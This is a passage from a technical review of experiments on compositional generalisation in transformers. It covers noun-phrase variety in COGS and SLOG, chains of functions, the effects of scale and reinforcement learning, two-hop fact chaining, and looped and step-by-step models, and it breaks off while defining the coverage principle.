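Moisio and colleagues suspected that the phrases with their own label had helped for a different reason. If the problem were only the order of terms and the variable numbers, adding these phrases to subjects, where the gap is, should be enough. When they repeated the experiment, accuracy was 32.0% with the phrases in both subjects and objects, but only 0.2% with the phrases in subjects alone. With the label "nmod", the same change lowered accuracy only slightly, from 83.8% to 81.8%.

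They conclude that the model needs evidence that subjects and objects belong to the same category. A phrase that occurs in both roles is such evidence because it suggests that whatever can be an object can also be a subject.

Type diversity measures this evidence by counting the rules for building phrases, not the phrases themselves. "A cat" and "the mice" come from the same rule, which combines a determiner with a noun. "A cat on a mat" requires another rule. "A cup on a table" would then add a new phrase but no new rule.

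To test the idea, Moisio and colleagues generated new versions of COGS with more kinds of noun phrase. They simplified the formulas somewhat and ignored the order of terms when scoring. Prepositional phrases still occurred only in objects during training. Each row of the table includes the additions from all the rows above it, and each result is an average over 12 runs.

| Added to the training data | Example | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects |
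|---|---|---|
| Nothing new in structure | a cat on a mat | 1.7% |
| Participial phrases in subjects | a dog eating a bone | 6.2% |
| Participial phrases in objects too | a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | a big dog | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | a mouse that walked | 55.4% |
| Plurals | big dogs | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | a mouse that will walk | 73.3% |
| Two invented structures | big dogs a1 a bone | 92.4% |

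The amount of data doesn't explain the increase. The first row already includes sentences made by swapping words, which enlarge the original set by 60%, and accuracy without them was 2.1%. The new tenses add variety to verbs but not to noun phrases, and their effect was smaller than the variation between runs, which fits the hypothesis.

The number of rules may not be the only thing that matters, however. The invented structures closely resemble prepositional phrases. "The dog a2 a deck" has the same shape as "the dog on a deck", and its formula also contains one relation between two nouns, but with a different label. Some of the final 19-point increase could therefore come from this resemblance. The additions are also cumulative, so the experiment doesn't show how much each would help by itself.

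The results on SLOG were much less even. With more varied noun phrases, more tenses and a revised notation, average accuracy on the 13 harder cases rose from 27.7% to 47.7%. Moisio and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the noun phrases. Accuracy on one test with relative clauses nested inside each other rose from nearly zero to about 80%. It rose from nearly zero to about 35% for prepositional phrases in subjects, but only from 0 to 1.8% for relative clauses in subjects. SLOG's training set leaves both kinds of phrase out of subjects, which may make models more likely to learn that a subject can't contain them.

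Notation still affected some of these results. For "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the models often used a question mark to mark both the thing returned and the person receiving it as unknown. They used the question mark more than once in 63.2% of their outputs when the formula followed the order of the sentence, but in only 18.1% when it introduced the jacket before assigning the roles.

### How far variety answers the objections

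The COGS and SLOG experiments varied the structures but included no matching comparison for words. The evidence that lexical and structural generalisation improve alike comes from the same team's SCAN variants, where a single word marked each tested structure. COGS has about 400 common nouns but originally had only three kinds of noun phrase, so a direct comparison would need a version with only a few nouns. Moisio and colleagues think the difference between words and structures would be insignificant in ordinary English, which has many more kinds of noun phrase than their data, but they did not test this.

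Their results refute the claim that transformers can't generalise structurally. The same small network went from 1.7% to 92.4% on prepositional phrases in subjects, although its training data contained none in that position. Architecture may still be part of the explanation, because transformers may need many examples of interchangeable phrases to learn what a parser with built-in categories can assume from the start. Added variety isn't always enough, since the score on relative clauses was only 1.8%.

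The fairness objection is also partly right. The enlarged training sets still contain no subject with a prepositional phrase, so a learner with only a lookup table would fail, and the test remains unfair by Geiger's standard. Transformers can still pass it, so the standard is too strict as a requirement. But the original COGS data contained little to indicate that a noun with a prepositional phrase could be a subject, and accuracy rose when other phrases supplied that information. A score of zero on the original test is therefore weak evidence that a transformer can't compose structures.

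## Known functions in new sequences

In SCAN and COGS, a model has to work out from examples how the words of a sentence fit together. A chain of functions is simpler, because the input lists the functions in the order the model should apply them. Each function is an atom, and a chain absent from training is a new combination. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer trained on a few dozen chains can compute thousands of new ones, provided it writes down the result of each function before applying the next.

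### A few dozen chains out of 3,125

The functions are random lookup tables that turn each of ten symbols into another. An input consists of a chain of five function names and a string of six symbols. Each place in the chain has its own four functions and can also hold the identity function, which changes nothing. That makes 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 functions and 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains.

Ramesh and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers from scratch in two formats, step-by-step and direct, on 100,000 examples each. For example, if f turns 3 into 7 and g turns 7 into 2, a step-by-step model given "f, g" and the symbol 3 writes 7 and then 2, while a direct model writes only 2.

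After training on only 30 to 100 chains, the step-by-step models got nearly every symbol right across all 3,125. But a model trained on each function only by itself, with the identity function in the other four places, failed on chains with several active functions. When ten of these chains were added to the training data, the model handled nearly all the others. Training on single functions may have failed because those examples never require the model to determine which of several functions comes next.

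The models did much worse when functions appeared in new positions. If any function can go in any position, there are 21⁵ possible chains, or about 4.1 million. Models trained only on chains with every function in its usual position failed on the rearranged ones, and adding 100 rearranged chains to the training data helped only partly.

Direct models failed on new chains even when their training data included 2,000 of the 3,125 chains. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the order of the network's layers. A direct model has to apply all the functions in one pass, so if it learns f in an early layer and g in a later one, it can compute f then g, but not g then f. To handle both orders, it would need copies of each function in several layers. A step-by-step model takes its own intermediate result as input, so it can use the same weights for every step. In a one-layer model, attention picked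 out the name of the next function and the symbol to change, and the feedforward network then looked up the result.

They also prove that a transformer with one layer per function can, in principle, compose directly. Training just doesn't find those weights.

Direct models did succeed in one case. Each chain consisted of one of 25 lookup tables and one of 25 permutations, which rearrange the six symbols without changing them. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, the model handled all 625. A lookup table changes only which symbols occur and a permutation changes only their positions, so applying them in either order gives the same result. A network can therefore learn them separately and apply them in parallel.

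### Chains that compute the same function

Other direct models had done well on some sets of unseen chains and failed completely on others. Pruthi and colleagues found that much of this variation depends on whether the test chains do anything new. They call two chains equivalent if they give the same output for every input under consideration, F(x) = F′(x). The degree of overlap between a test and its training data is then

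$$\delta = \frac{\text{number of test chains equivalent to some training chain}}{\text{number of test chains}}$$

Three simple functions can serve as an example: "reverse" reverses a string, "sort" puts its letters in alphabetical order, and "next" replaces each letter with the one after it. There are six chains of two different functions:

| Chain | Used for | Result for "cab" |
|---|---|---|
| reverse, next | Training | cbd |
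| sort, next | Training | bcd |
| next, sort | Training | bcd |
| sort, reverse | Training | cba |
| next, reverse | Test | cbd |
| reverse, sort | Test | abc |

The chain "next, reverse" always gives the same result as "reverse, next", which occurs in training. No training chain computes the same function as "reverse, sort". So δ is 1/2, and a direct model that ignored the order of the names could get half the test right without composing anything.

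Pruthi and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on two sets of six functions. One set consists of random lookup tables for the 26 letters, and no two chains of these compute the same function. The other set has more varied functions, such as sorting a string, keeping only its vowels and finding its most frequent letter, and many chains of these are equivalent. Each chain has two to six different functions. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the chains of a given length and tested them on the rest. In some versions, they padded every chain to a length of seven with identity functions.

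| Functions | Identity functions added | Direct models | Step-by-step models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | No | 0% at every length | Nearly perfect |
| Lookup tables | Yes | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Varied | No | Good, especially on chains of four to six | Nearly perfect |
| Varied | Yes | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |

The direct models that scored 0% had learned their training chains well and could apply them to new strings. A model with 12 layers did no better on new chains. Identity functions leave their input unchanged, but including them in the chains raised the score from zero to nearly perfect, because the same chain with the identity function in a different position had usually occurred in training.

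Even then, the models needed several examples of each equivalence. In one experiment, the identity function could take any of seven places among six lookup tables, which gives seven equivalent versions of every chain. The models had to see at least four or five of the seven in training before they could handle the others, so they had not simply learned that the identity function does nothing.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the test size fixed and varied δ for chains of six varied functions. Accuracy was 0.4% when no test chains had an equivalent in training, 10% when half did, and 78% when all did. Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained model, showed the same trend after fine-tuning.

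These figures use a loose definition of equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues linked two chains if they agreed on at least 1% of 1,000 random strings, and then put all chains connected by such links into one class. Two chains in the same class may therefore rarely give the same answer. They repeated the experiment with stricter definitions:

| Agreement needed to link two chains | Accuracy with no overlap | Accuracy with full overlap |
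|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The middle column supports their explanation better than the trend from left to right does. In the 50% row, for example, no test chain agrees with any training chain on more than about half of the strings. A model that answered each test chain as if it were one particular training chain could therefore be right at most about half the time. The model scored 28%. Accuracy stays below the row's limit in every row except the first, where other runs gave between 0.4% and 1.8%.

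The evidence supports the claim that direct models fail when one function has to be applied to the output of another and the order matters. Pruthi and colleagues conclude more broadly that direct models can't generalise to chains that compute a new function. The models' success with lookup tables and permutations is an exception to that conclusion, because each of those 625 pairs computes a different function.

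### Coverage by position and by pair

Step-by-step models don't depend on equivalent chains, but they do depend on coverage. Pruthi and colleagues measure gaps in coverage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows as the test relies more on things that were rare in training. Let p_j(f) be the share of training chains that have function f in place j, and q_j(f) the share of test chains. For chains of k functions, the position-wise shift is

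$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_f q_j(f)\,\ln\frac{q_j(f)}{p_j(f)}$$

The pair-wise shift does the same for neighbouring functions, where p(f, g) and q(f, g) are the shares of all neighbouring pairs that consist of f followed by g:

$$D_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{f,g} q(f,g)\,\ln\frac{q(f,g)}{p(f,g)}$$

In the example with "cab", "next" and "reverse" each come first in one of the four training chains and one of the two test chains. "Sort" never comes first in the test chains. The value for the first place is therefore ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2 = 0.69. The value for the second place is also 0.69, so D_pos is 0.69.

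D_pair is infinite because neither test pair occurs in training. The same is true of every new chain of two functions, so the pair-wise measure is useful only for longer chains, which can be new even when all their neighbouring pairs occur in training. For example, the training chains "a, b, d" and "d, b, c" together contain both neighbouring pairs of the new chain "a, b, c".

The researchers varied the position-wise shift by favouring half of the functions at each position in training and the other half in the test. At the strongest setting, a favoured function had 220 times the weight of the others. Accuracy fell steadily as this shift, D_pos, increased, in both direct and step-by-step models. It fell faster with the varied functions, apparently because equivalent chains lead models to take shortcuts. Step-by-step models trained on these functions sometimes wrote wrong intermediate strings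 and still reached the correct answer. With lookup tables, which don't allow such shortcuts, correct answers always came with correct intermediate steps.

Part of the decline occurred because stronger bias also reduced the number of distinct training chains, from 360 to 50. When the researchers compared the models with others trained on equally few chains without the bias, the effect of coverage was smaller for the varied functions but still significant. For the lookup tables, coverage accounted for nearly all the decline.

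Gaps in pair coverage mattered less. Step-by-step models trained on lookup tables still performed well unless some pairs were missing from training altogether. Models trained on chains with a fixed number of functions did well on chains of similar length but much worse on others, where the identity functions used as padding put the real functions in unfamiliar positions.

### Programs that solve the same problem

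Pruthi and colleagues then looked for the effect of equivalence in ordinary code. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, includes a test in which a model predicts a program's output. Different programmers' solutions to the same problem are equivalent, since they should give the same output for every input.

The researchers chose nine problems with six solutions each. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100,000 examples, which included solutions to none, five or all nine of these problems. For each problem included, they trained the model on four of the six solutions and tested it on the remaining ones. Accuracy improved substantially for problems that had other solutions in the training set, but only slightly for the rest. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this, so the model wasn't just using a problem's name to guess the output.

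This is weaker evidence than the string experiments. Real programs differ in length, structure and the libraries they use, and the researchers could not control for these differences. They don't claim that equivalence is the only reason for the improvement. Solutions to the same problem may also contain similar lines of code, and their outputs tend to look alike, so the model could have benefited without learning that two programs compute the same function. Performance on a few of the nine problems improved even without equivalent programs in training.

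### Why two operations may not have been enough

These results help to explain why the DataAlchemy models almost never rotated a string twice correctly after training on the other three sequences of rotations and shifts. The models wrote out their intermediate strings, so they didn't have the problem that direct models have. Rotating twice restores the original string, which no training sequence did, so they couldn't reuse the answer from an equivalent sequence either. But step-by-step models trained on lookup tables also had no equivalent sequences, and they were nearly perfect.

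Lack of variety is a more likely explanation, since a shift followed every first rotation in training. In the experiments with six lookup tables, training included 24 of the 30 two-function chains, so an average of four different functions followed each first function. Ramesh and colleagues also had good results with only four lookup tables and the identity function when all five could appear in any position. Training may therefore not need many functions if it combines a few in enough ways.

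D_pos doesn't reflect this difference. Rotation comes first in one of the three training sequences and second in another, so D_pos for the held-out double rotation is ln 3 = 1.10. With ten functions and the same sequence held out, rotation would come first in only 9 of 99 training sequences, and D_pos would rise to ln 11 = 2.40, even though the test should be easier because the training sequences would be more varied. D_pos is therefore useful for comparing splits of the same set of sequences, but not experiments with different numbers of functions.

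Rotation and the shift commute, so applying them in either order gives the same result. This equivalence may have worsened the models' performance, but it can't be the main cause of their failures, because they also failed with an operation that doesn't commute with the shift.

It remains a conjecture that lack of variety explains the failure. The DataAlchemy models were also much smaller than the others, although larger versions failed in the same way, and they used a different format, rewriting the list of remaining operations after each step. No chain in the experiments by Pruthi and colleagues used a function twice, so they didn't test anything like a double rotation. A direct test would add operations to DataAlchemy one at a time, keep everything else the same, and see when the models begin to rotate twice.

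### More functions and larger networks

If variety is what matters, networks should compose better as the number of training combinations grows. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, found exactly this in plain fully connected networks. Their tasks don't form chains, however. Each task selects up to K of M modules and combines them all at once:

$$y = \Omega\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k} z_k\,\Theta_k\,x\Big)$$

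Each Θ_k is a module's table of weights, z_k is how strongly the task uses that module, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Ω is the final layer, which all tasks share. The network receives the input x and a description of the task, and must produce y.

Redhardt and colleagues held out up to 99.9% of the possible tasks. Networks generalised better to these held-out tasks when they were trained on more tasks, and the number of training tasks needed for good results grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also generalised better, even though they had more capacity to memorise.

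They also prove that a network can approximate all the tasks to within an error of ε with a number of neurons proportional to M/ε², where M is the number of modules. For a fixed error, going from 16 modules to 32 doubles this bound, while the number of ways to choose three modules rises from 560 to 4,960. A network that stored every combination separately would therefore become much larger than one that composes as modules were added. The proof doesn't show that training will find the compact solution, but the experiments suggest that it often does.

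When a network generalised well, a linear formula could recover the task's modules from the network's internal activity, even if the network had received only examples of the task instead of a description. In that case, the formula could not recover the modules from the input, but it could recover them from the third layer with an R² of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. In networks that failed, this information was often missing from the deeper layers, even when the input had listed the modules. The pattern was weaker in four image generators, which drew unusual combinations more successfully when their internal activity identified the parts. These correlations don't show that representing the parts in this way causes the success.

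Scale didn't make up for poor coverage. Networks failed if a module never occurred in training, or if one group of modules never occurred together with the rest. They also did worse if some modules were rare.

In *CTL++*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) had found similar failures in chains of lookup tables. They divided the functions into two groups. In one test, the training chains alternated between groups, and each test chain stayed within one group. Transformers were perfect on new alternating chains but got only 21% right on the single-group chains. In the opposite test, each training chain stayed within one group and the test chains alternated. Accuracy averaged 75%, but only one run in five got above 95%. Training also included every function by itself, so the models had learned the single functions.

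The researchers examined one of these direct models, a modified transformer, after an unsuccessful run and found that it had two different vectors for the symbol 6, one for each group of functions. The run failed because a function that had only received one of these vectors couldn't use the other. In successful runs, all functions shared one vector for each symbol. A step-by-step model should largely avoid this problem because it turns every result into a token and reads it back through the same embedding.

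In a third test, Csordás and colleagues let some functions work with both groups during training. Perfect accuracy required 16 of the 32 functions to work with both, and each of those 16 had to receive at least six of the eight symbols from both groups. They consider this an unrealistic amount of data for a domain like natural language.

In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) report more recent evidence against a simple effect of scale. They trained four kinds of transformer, with about a million weights each, to apply transformations such as moving or rotating to coloured shapes on a grid. One kind repeats its layers as many times as needed.

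| Training | Test | Accuracy on familiar sequences | Accuracy on new sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single transformations and some pairs | New pairs | 17–81% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Some pairs only | New pairs | 18–79% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Single transformations and pairs | Sequences of three | 29–84% | 4–8% |

In *COGITAO*, larger models, longer training and more examples didn't help much. But the added examples used the same sequences, whereas Redhardt and colleagues mainly increased the number of different tasks. The *COGITAO* models also produced only the final grid, so their near-zero scores are consistent with those of other models that give only the final answer. One common error was to apply a transformation from training, such as moving a shape right when the instruction was to move it up.

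### Whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine functions

All these models learned by imitating correct outputs. Reinforcement learning instead builds on a model's own successful attempts. Researchers dispute whether this teaches large language models anything new or only makes them use existing abilities more often.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model can combine known functions in new sequences, using functions that transform strings. The model first learned the single functions and then received reinforcement learning on combinations of them. It could then handle combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had no such effect. The data released with the paper include training problems at levels 1 and 2 and a test set at level 8.

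The skill carried over to a different task on which the model had never practised combining functions, but only if the model already knew that task's individual functions. Reinforcement learning had taught it something about combining functions in general.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with those of Yuan and colleagues, a tension the paper acknowledges. Its problems link several small calculations, each using the result of the one before. The model already knew the single calculations. Reinforcement learning greatly improved its performance on problems with three to five calculations if its fine-tuning data had also included problems with two. Without those examples, the model didn't improve at all.

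The difficulty of the practice problems could explain the difference. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an answer that the model sometimes produces. A model that has never combined two calculations may occasionally solve a problem with two parts, but it will almost never solve one with five, so it has nothing to learn from. No experiment has compared the two set-ups directly.

Practice on short combinations also helps with longer ones in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the second requires the answer to the first. After reinforcement learning on these pairs, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. Both models already had considerable mathematical ability, so they probably had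 the single skills and some ability to combine them before this training.

New structures are harder for models than extra length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. After reinforcement learning, the model could use more numbers than in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. It learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones, and stayed unreliable when most of the nesting was on the right. The model wasn't taught the parts separately first, but any pretrained language model knows basic arithmetic.

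In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results when the combinations themselves were missing from training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 7B on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills separately, then tested it on problems that required both. Accuracy on the single skills often rose above 69%, and on one type of geometry problem it rose from 13% by nearly 70 points. Accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by about 6 points or less.

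These problems demand more than applying one known function after another. One pair of skills consists of finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1=(x^2+1)(x^3-1), \qquad x^4-3x^2-4=(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that found the real roots of both polynomials and looked for common ones would miss it. Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that a model could solve by using its skills in sequence, so their result doesn't contradict the success with chains of string functions. Some skills also remained weak after training. Accuracy on pattern matching, for example, reached only 22%, and a model can't be expected to combine a skill that it mostly lacks.

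*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* reports modest gains on SCAN and CFQ, also with models that had learned the parts before reinforcement learning. The models first trained on correct answers because reinforcement learning from scratch was unstable. Rewarding only exact answers then worked about as well as also giving credit for correct parts and structure.

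Here, reinforcement learning mainly helped the models choose answers they could already produce. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* found a larger change in a transformer pretrained on rules for rewriting symbols. Rewarded only for correct final answers, the transformer learned to solve problems that it had rarely solved before reinforcement learning, even with far more attempts. Its pretraining had again included the individual rewriting steps.

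In nearly all these studies, the model knew the parts before reinforcement learning began, and the largest gains came from practice on combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, but training on single skills was often not enough for the combined tasks. Similarly, the small step-by-step transformers couldn't carry out chains after learning 21 functions one at a time, but they needed only ten chains in training to start doing so.

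## Facts learned singly and never combined

Unlike training on combinations of those functions, training on some chains of facts may not help a model with other chains. A standard transformer that answers directly can learn two facts perfectly and train on hundreds of thousands of chains made from other facts, yet still fail to chain these two.

Suppose a model has learned that Lima is the capital of Peru and that Peru is in South America. To name the continent of the country whose capital is Lima, it has to chain the two facts. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning and call Peru, which links the facts, the bridge entity. In these experiments, the atom is a fact and the combination is a chain of two facts.

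### Practised facts and isolated facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers from scratch on random facts about 2,000 invented entities. There are 200 relations, such as "capital of". Each entity has 20 of them, and each of these leads to a random other entity, which makes 40,000 facts. Two facts that share a bridge entity b form a chain:

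$$(h, r_1, b)\ \text{and}\ (b, r_2, t)\ \Rightarrow\ (h, r_1, r_2, t)$$

The model receives h and the two relations, and must output t without writing b. In the example, h is Lima, b is Peru and t is South America.

The training data contain all 40,000 facts singly. They also contain chains (273,600 in the main experiment) built from 95% of the facts, the practised facts. The other 5%, the isolated facts, never occur in a training chain, much as "jump" in SCAN appeared in training only by itself. But each entity has on average one isolated fact among its 20, so its token occurs in many training chains. Untrained vectors therefore can't explain a failure here. The test is also fair, since the model has learned both facts in each test chain and was trained on thousands of examples of the rule for chaining.

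The eight-layer model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, it had never got more than 9.2% of the unseen chains of practised facts right. With about 50 times as much training, it solved nearly all of them. This is a case of grokking, in which a model generalises long after it fits its training data. On chains of isolated facts, the model scored zero even after 2 million steps.

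Using larger models, two-token names or more facts didn't change this. The speed of grokking depended on the number of training chains per practised fact, which was 7.2 in the main experiment. With 18, the model reached 96.7% on unseen chains of practised facts before it had finished fitting the training data.

### Why the upper layers lack the facts they need

Wang and colleagues used two methods to find out how the model answers. The logit lens applies the unembedding to a vector from inside the network to show which token the vector is closest to. Causal tracing runs the model on two slightly different questions, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes.

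After grokking, the model worked in two stages. The lower layers, up to layer 5, looked up the first fact, so that the vector at the position of r₁ encoded the bridge entity. Layers 6 to 8 then combined the bridge entity with r₂ and looked up the second fact.

The model therefore needs the second fact in its upper layers. In a standard transformer every layer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact that only the lower layers store. Training on chains forces the model to store another copy of every fact that comes second in some chain, but nothing forces it to copy an isolated fact. Given "Lima, capital of, continent", it would find Peru in the lower layers but have no entry for Peru's continent in the upper ones. Wang and colleagues confirmed that layer 5 encoded the right bridge entity in these failed chains. Direct models that learn functions in fixed layers have much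 the same problem when the functions change order.

The two copies also help to explain grokking. A model that memorises everything has to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 chains, a total of 313,600 items. A model that chains facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Memorising comes first because it is quicker to learn, but weight decay favours the solution that needs less storage. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay sped up grokking. Adding facts at the same ratio of chains to facts didn't, which is also consistent, because the storage needed for each solution then grows by the same proportion.

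Another task from the same paper tests this explanation. The facts give the values of 20 attributes, such as age, for 1,000 entities, and the model has to compare two entities, for example to determine which is older. Training includes every fact singly but leaves 10% of them out of all comparisons. After grokking, the same kind of transformer could compare entities using these isolated facts too. It looked up both values in parallel in its lower layers, where it had stored all the facts, so it didn't need a second copy. Isolated facts are thus a problem only when the model has to look up one fact after another.

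### Only the second fact needs practice

If the upper layers are the problem, a model should be able to use an isolated fact as the first step of a chain. Wang and colleagues had tested only chains in which both facts were isolated. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested all four combinations of isolated and non-isolated facts on a dataset built the same way.

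| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy of a standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Just over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% |

As predicted, only the second fact needs to have appeared in training chains, although success with an isolated first fact came later in training and stayed incomplete. Longer training is unlikely to help in the other two cases, because the model already trained for 3.5 million steps of at least 1,024 examples each, more than 11,000 passes through the data.

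Zhang and colleagues then examined the vector that represents the bridge entity after layer 5. They took a training chain that passed through some entity, say Peru, and replaced this vector with one from a different fact that also ended in Peru. If the model has one general way of representing Peru, the answer should stay the same. Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. Replacements from practised facts began to work around the time the model began to solve unseen chains of practised facts. Replacements from isolated facts began to work later, as accuracy rose on chains that start with an isolated fact. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model relies on it, but the matching timing doesn't prove that one change caused the other.

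They also looked at what the upper layers learn from single facts. For a single fact, they tried to predict the final vector at the relation's position from the layer-5 vector at the same position, using one fixed matrix W:

$$h_{\text{final}} \approx W\,h_{5}$$

The prediction was almost perfect. The matrix receives nothing from the entity's position, so the layer-5 vector must already have contained the answer, and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output. The prediction was much worse for chains, because the upper layers still had to bring in the bridge entity and look up the second fact.

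Blocking attention led to the same conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the relation's position from attending to the entity's position in layers 6 to 8, the model could still recall most single facts, but accuracy on chains dropped to nearly zero when they stopped the position of r₂ from attending to that of r₁ in those layers. This makes Wang's explanation more specific. Training on a single fact teaches the upper layers to pass on an answer found in the lower layers, but doesn't train them to find it.

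The most direct evidence comes from extra training that Zhang and colleagues gave layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts. The layers received the internal vectors for the entity and the relation as input instead of their tokens. Although this training contained no chains of isolated facts, accuracy rose substantially in both of the cases that had failed. The training took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training.

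### Running the same layers more than once

A simpler remedy is to let both lookups use the same weights. Wang and colleagues had tried this by giving the last four layers the same weights as the first four. The model learned to chain isolated facts, though much more slowly than facts it had practised combining.

In April 2026, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied such looped transformers in more detail. Their model passes its vectors through the same four layers R times:

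$$h^{(r+1)} = f_\theta(h^{(r)}), \qquad r = 0, \dots, R-1$$

Here h⁽⁰⁾ contains the embeddings, and f_θ is the stack of four layers. The experiment again used 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 273,600 training chains.

| Model | Chains of isolated facts |
|---|---|
| Four layers, used once | Fails |
| Eight different layers, used once | Fails |
| Four layers, used twice | Learns them in about 7,000 epochs |
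| Four layers, used four times | Learns them in about 2,000 epochs |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. With batches of 512 examples, 7,000 epochs are about 4.3 million steps and 2,000 epochs are about 1.2 million. The model with four passes also needed less wall-clock time, although each of its steps takes longer. The eight-layer model does as much computation per answer as the four-layer model run twice, so the benefit comes from sharing the weights, not from extra computation.

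Training went through three stages. At first, the model memorised the training chains, and Kohli and colleagues could find no reliable trace of the bridge entity in its internal vectors. Then the bridge entity became readable from those vectors, and the model began to solve unseen chains of practised facts. It began to chain isolated facts only when it was nearly perfect on the unseen chains of practised facts.

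Their analysis of the eight-layer model suggests another reason it failed. On chains of isolated facts, the bridge entity became readable only in layer 7 or later, leaving hardly any layers for the second lookup. Wang and colleagues had found it in layer 5. Training length may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues found that the vectors from isolated facts become usable late in training. But a late first lookup can't fully explain the failure, because their standard model solved most chains that began with an isolated fact and almost none that ended with one.

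Zhang and colleagues also trained looped models, which ran the shared layers twice, and found their performance less than perfect when both facts were isolated. They tested two designs on the invented facts and on facts about real people and related entities from Wikidata, a public database.

| Design and data | Both practised | Only the first isolated | Only the second isolated | Both isolated |
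|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, invented facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama, invented facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Elsewhere the paper reports about 60%, rather than 84%, for the GPT-2 design on invented facts. Deeper looped models did better, so the two figures may come from models of different depths. A model with four layers in total reached about 10%.

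Looping works only if the layers can process their own output as they would a new input. Zhang and colleagues compared the vector for the bridge entity at the start of the second pass with the vector for the same entity when it begins a single fact. Their cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero at the same depth in the standard one. The looped model had learned to represent a bridge entity such as Peru in much the same way whether it had inferred the entity or received it as input, so the facts it had learned about Peru were available for the second step.

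Looped models can also handle chains longer than any in their training data. Using a smaller set of facts, Kohli and colleagues started training with chains of two facts and added longer ones as the model learned each length. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 facts. With more passes at test time, it could solve chains of up to 24. Too many passes made the answers worse, an effect known as overthinking.

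An earlier version of this test had given much better results, with high accuracy on chains of 80 facts. But the model was guessing the final entity from the last few relations alone. Kohli and colleagues then changed the data so that no relation led from two entities to the same one, which meant the last few relations were no longer enough to determine the answer.

### Writing down the middle step

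Writing down the bridge entity also lets a model use its lower layers for both lookups. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of transformer on the same kind of data, but required it to write the bridge entity before the answer. Within about 4,000 training steps, the model solved nearly all unseen chains of practised facts. It also reached nearly 100% accuracy on chains of isolated facts, higher than the looped models of Zhang and colleagues.

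Once the model has written "Peru", the token re-enters the network at the bottom, where the lower layers store every fact about Peru. Two layers were enough for this. Writing the token therefore works like looping the layers. Yao and colleagues tested this similarity by running the layers of a trained step-by-step model twice without letting it write the bridge entity. They could still read the correct answer from its final vectors.

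They attribute the failure of direct models to pairs of relations that never occurred together in training, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. The 200 relations form 40,000 ordered pairs, and 273,600 training chains give each pair about seven examples on average. Almost every pair in the test will therefore have occurred in training with other entities. The test differs from training in that it uses these particular facts in a chain.

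The model was largely unaffected when fewer than 20% of the training chains had a wrong final answer, but errors in both the bridge entity and the answer did much more damage. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports that written steps help with chained facts and with sorting, where accuracy on one out-of-distribution test was 92% with steps and 18% without. On another task, models failed with or without them. Step-by-step training also requires someone to supply the bridge entity for every training chain, whereas a looped model can learn from the answers alone.

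### The coverage principle

Layer storage explains what goes wrong in one kind of network. The coverage principle, from *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), is more general. It formally describes how much any learner could work out from the training data just by swapping parts that behave alike.

They call two fragments of an input functionally k-equivalent if they meet two conditions:

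- The training data show both fragments in at least k identical contexts.
- In every such context, both fragments lead to the same output.

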